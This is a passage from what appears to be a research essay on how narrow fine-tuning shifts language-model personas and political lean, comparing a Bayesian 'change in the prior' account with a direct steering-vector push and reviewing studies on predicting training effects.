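Graham and colleagues tried a similar remedy, mixing their economics data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still leaned left in all ten political categories. The right-leaning model kept a clear shift in only two. Overfitting to a shared concept therefore explains part of the shift, but probably not all of it. The partial effect is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because an answer about cooking or spreadsheets is weak evidence of the author's politics.

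### A change in the prior

The steering vector and the Bayesian explanation may describe the same change. For two concepts, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

If a concept becomes more common, only its prior odds change, so its log odds rise by the same amount in every context. In the earlier example of documents made mostly of "x" (type A) or mostly of "y" (type B), raising type A from 50% to 90% of documents adds log 9, or 2.197, to its log odds. A network that stores these log odds along one direction of its residual stream could make the whole adjustment by adding a constant vector.

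But a constant vector could also raise the probability of "x" directly, without changing any estimate of the document type. The two possibilities differ when the context gives strong evidence against the concept:

| Context | Before fine-tuning | After a change in the prior | After a direct push towards "x" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x y | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| y y y y | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

After four y's, the document is almost certainly type B, so a change in the prior makes hardly any difference, while a direct push still has a large effect. Researchers could run a similar test on the nineteenth-century model by giving it passages with more and more references to modern life. If fine-tuning has changed a prior, the persona should fade as the evidence against it builds up, whereas a learned habit of using old-fashioned words should persist.

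There is evidence for both explanations. Words for caution in several languages suggest a concept, and so does the effect of a wellness magazine's tone on opinions about architecture. The preference for turning right suggests word association. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that, after a suitable rescaling, how often a persona appears in one field is roughly linearly related to how often it appears in another, across model families. We would expect this if one internal quantity controlled the persona everywhere, but that quantity could be a push towards either a concept or associated words.

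Even a change in the prior would support only part of the latent-concept account, which says that the forward pass infers concepts from the context. In the city experiment, the weight updates combined thousands of distances to identify Paris, and the forward pass then used the result. The experiment shows that the model had a concept of Paris that training could connect to a new name, but it doesn't show how well the model infers such concepts from a prompt.

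Predicting the effects of training would be a harder test for any of these explanations, and people are not yet good at it. Ye and colleagues collected thousands of datasets with unexpected effects and asked machine-learning researchers to predict what 64 of these datasets would do. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. The search for the datasets used one small model, but many of them also affected models from other families. This suggests that the effects depend partly on associations common to the models' training text, and less on the peculiarities of a single network.
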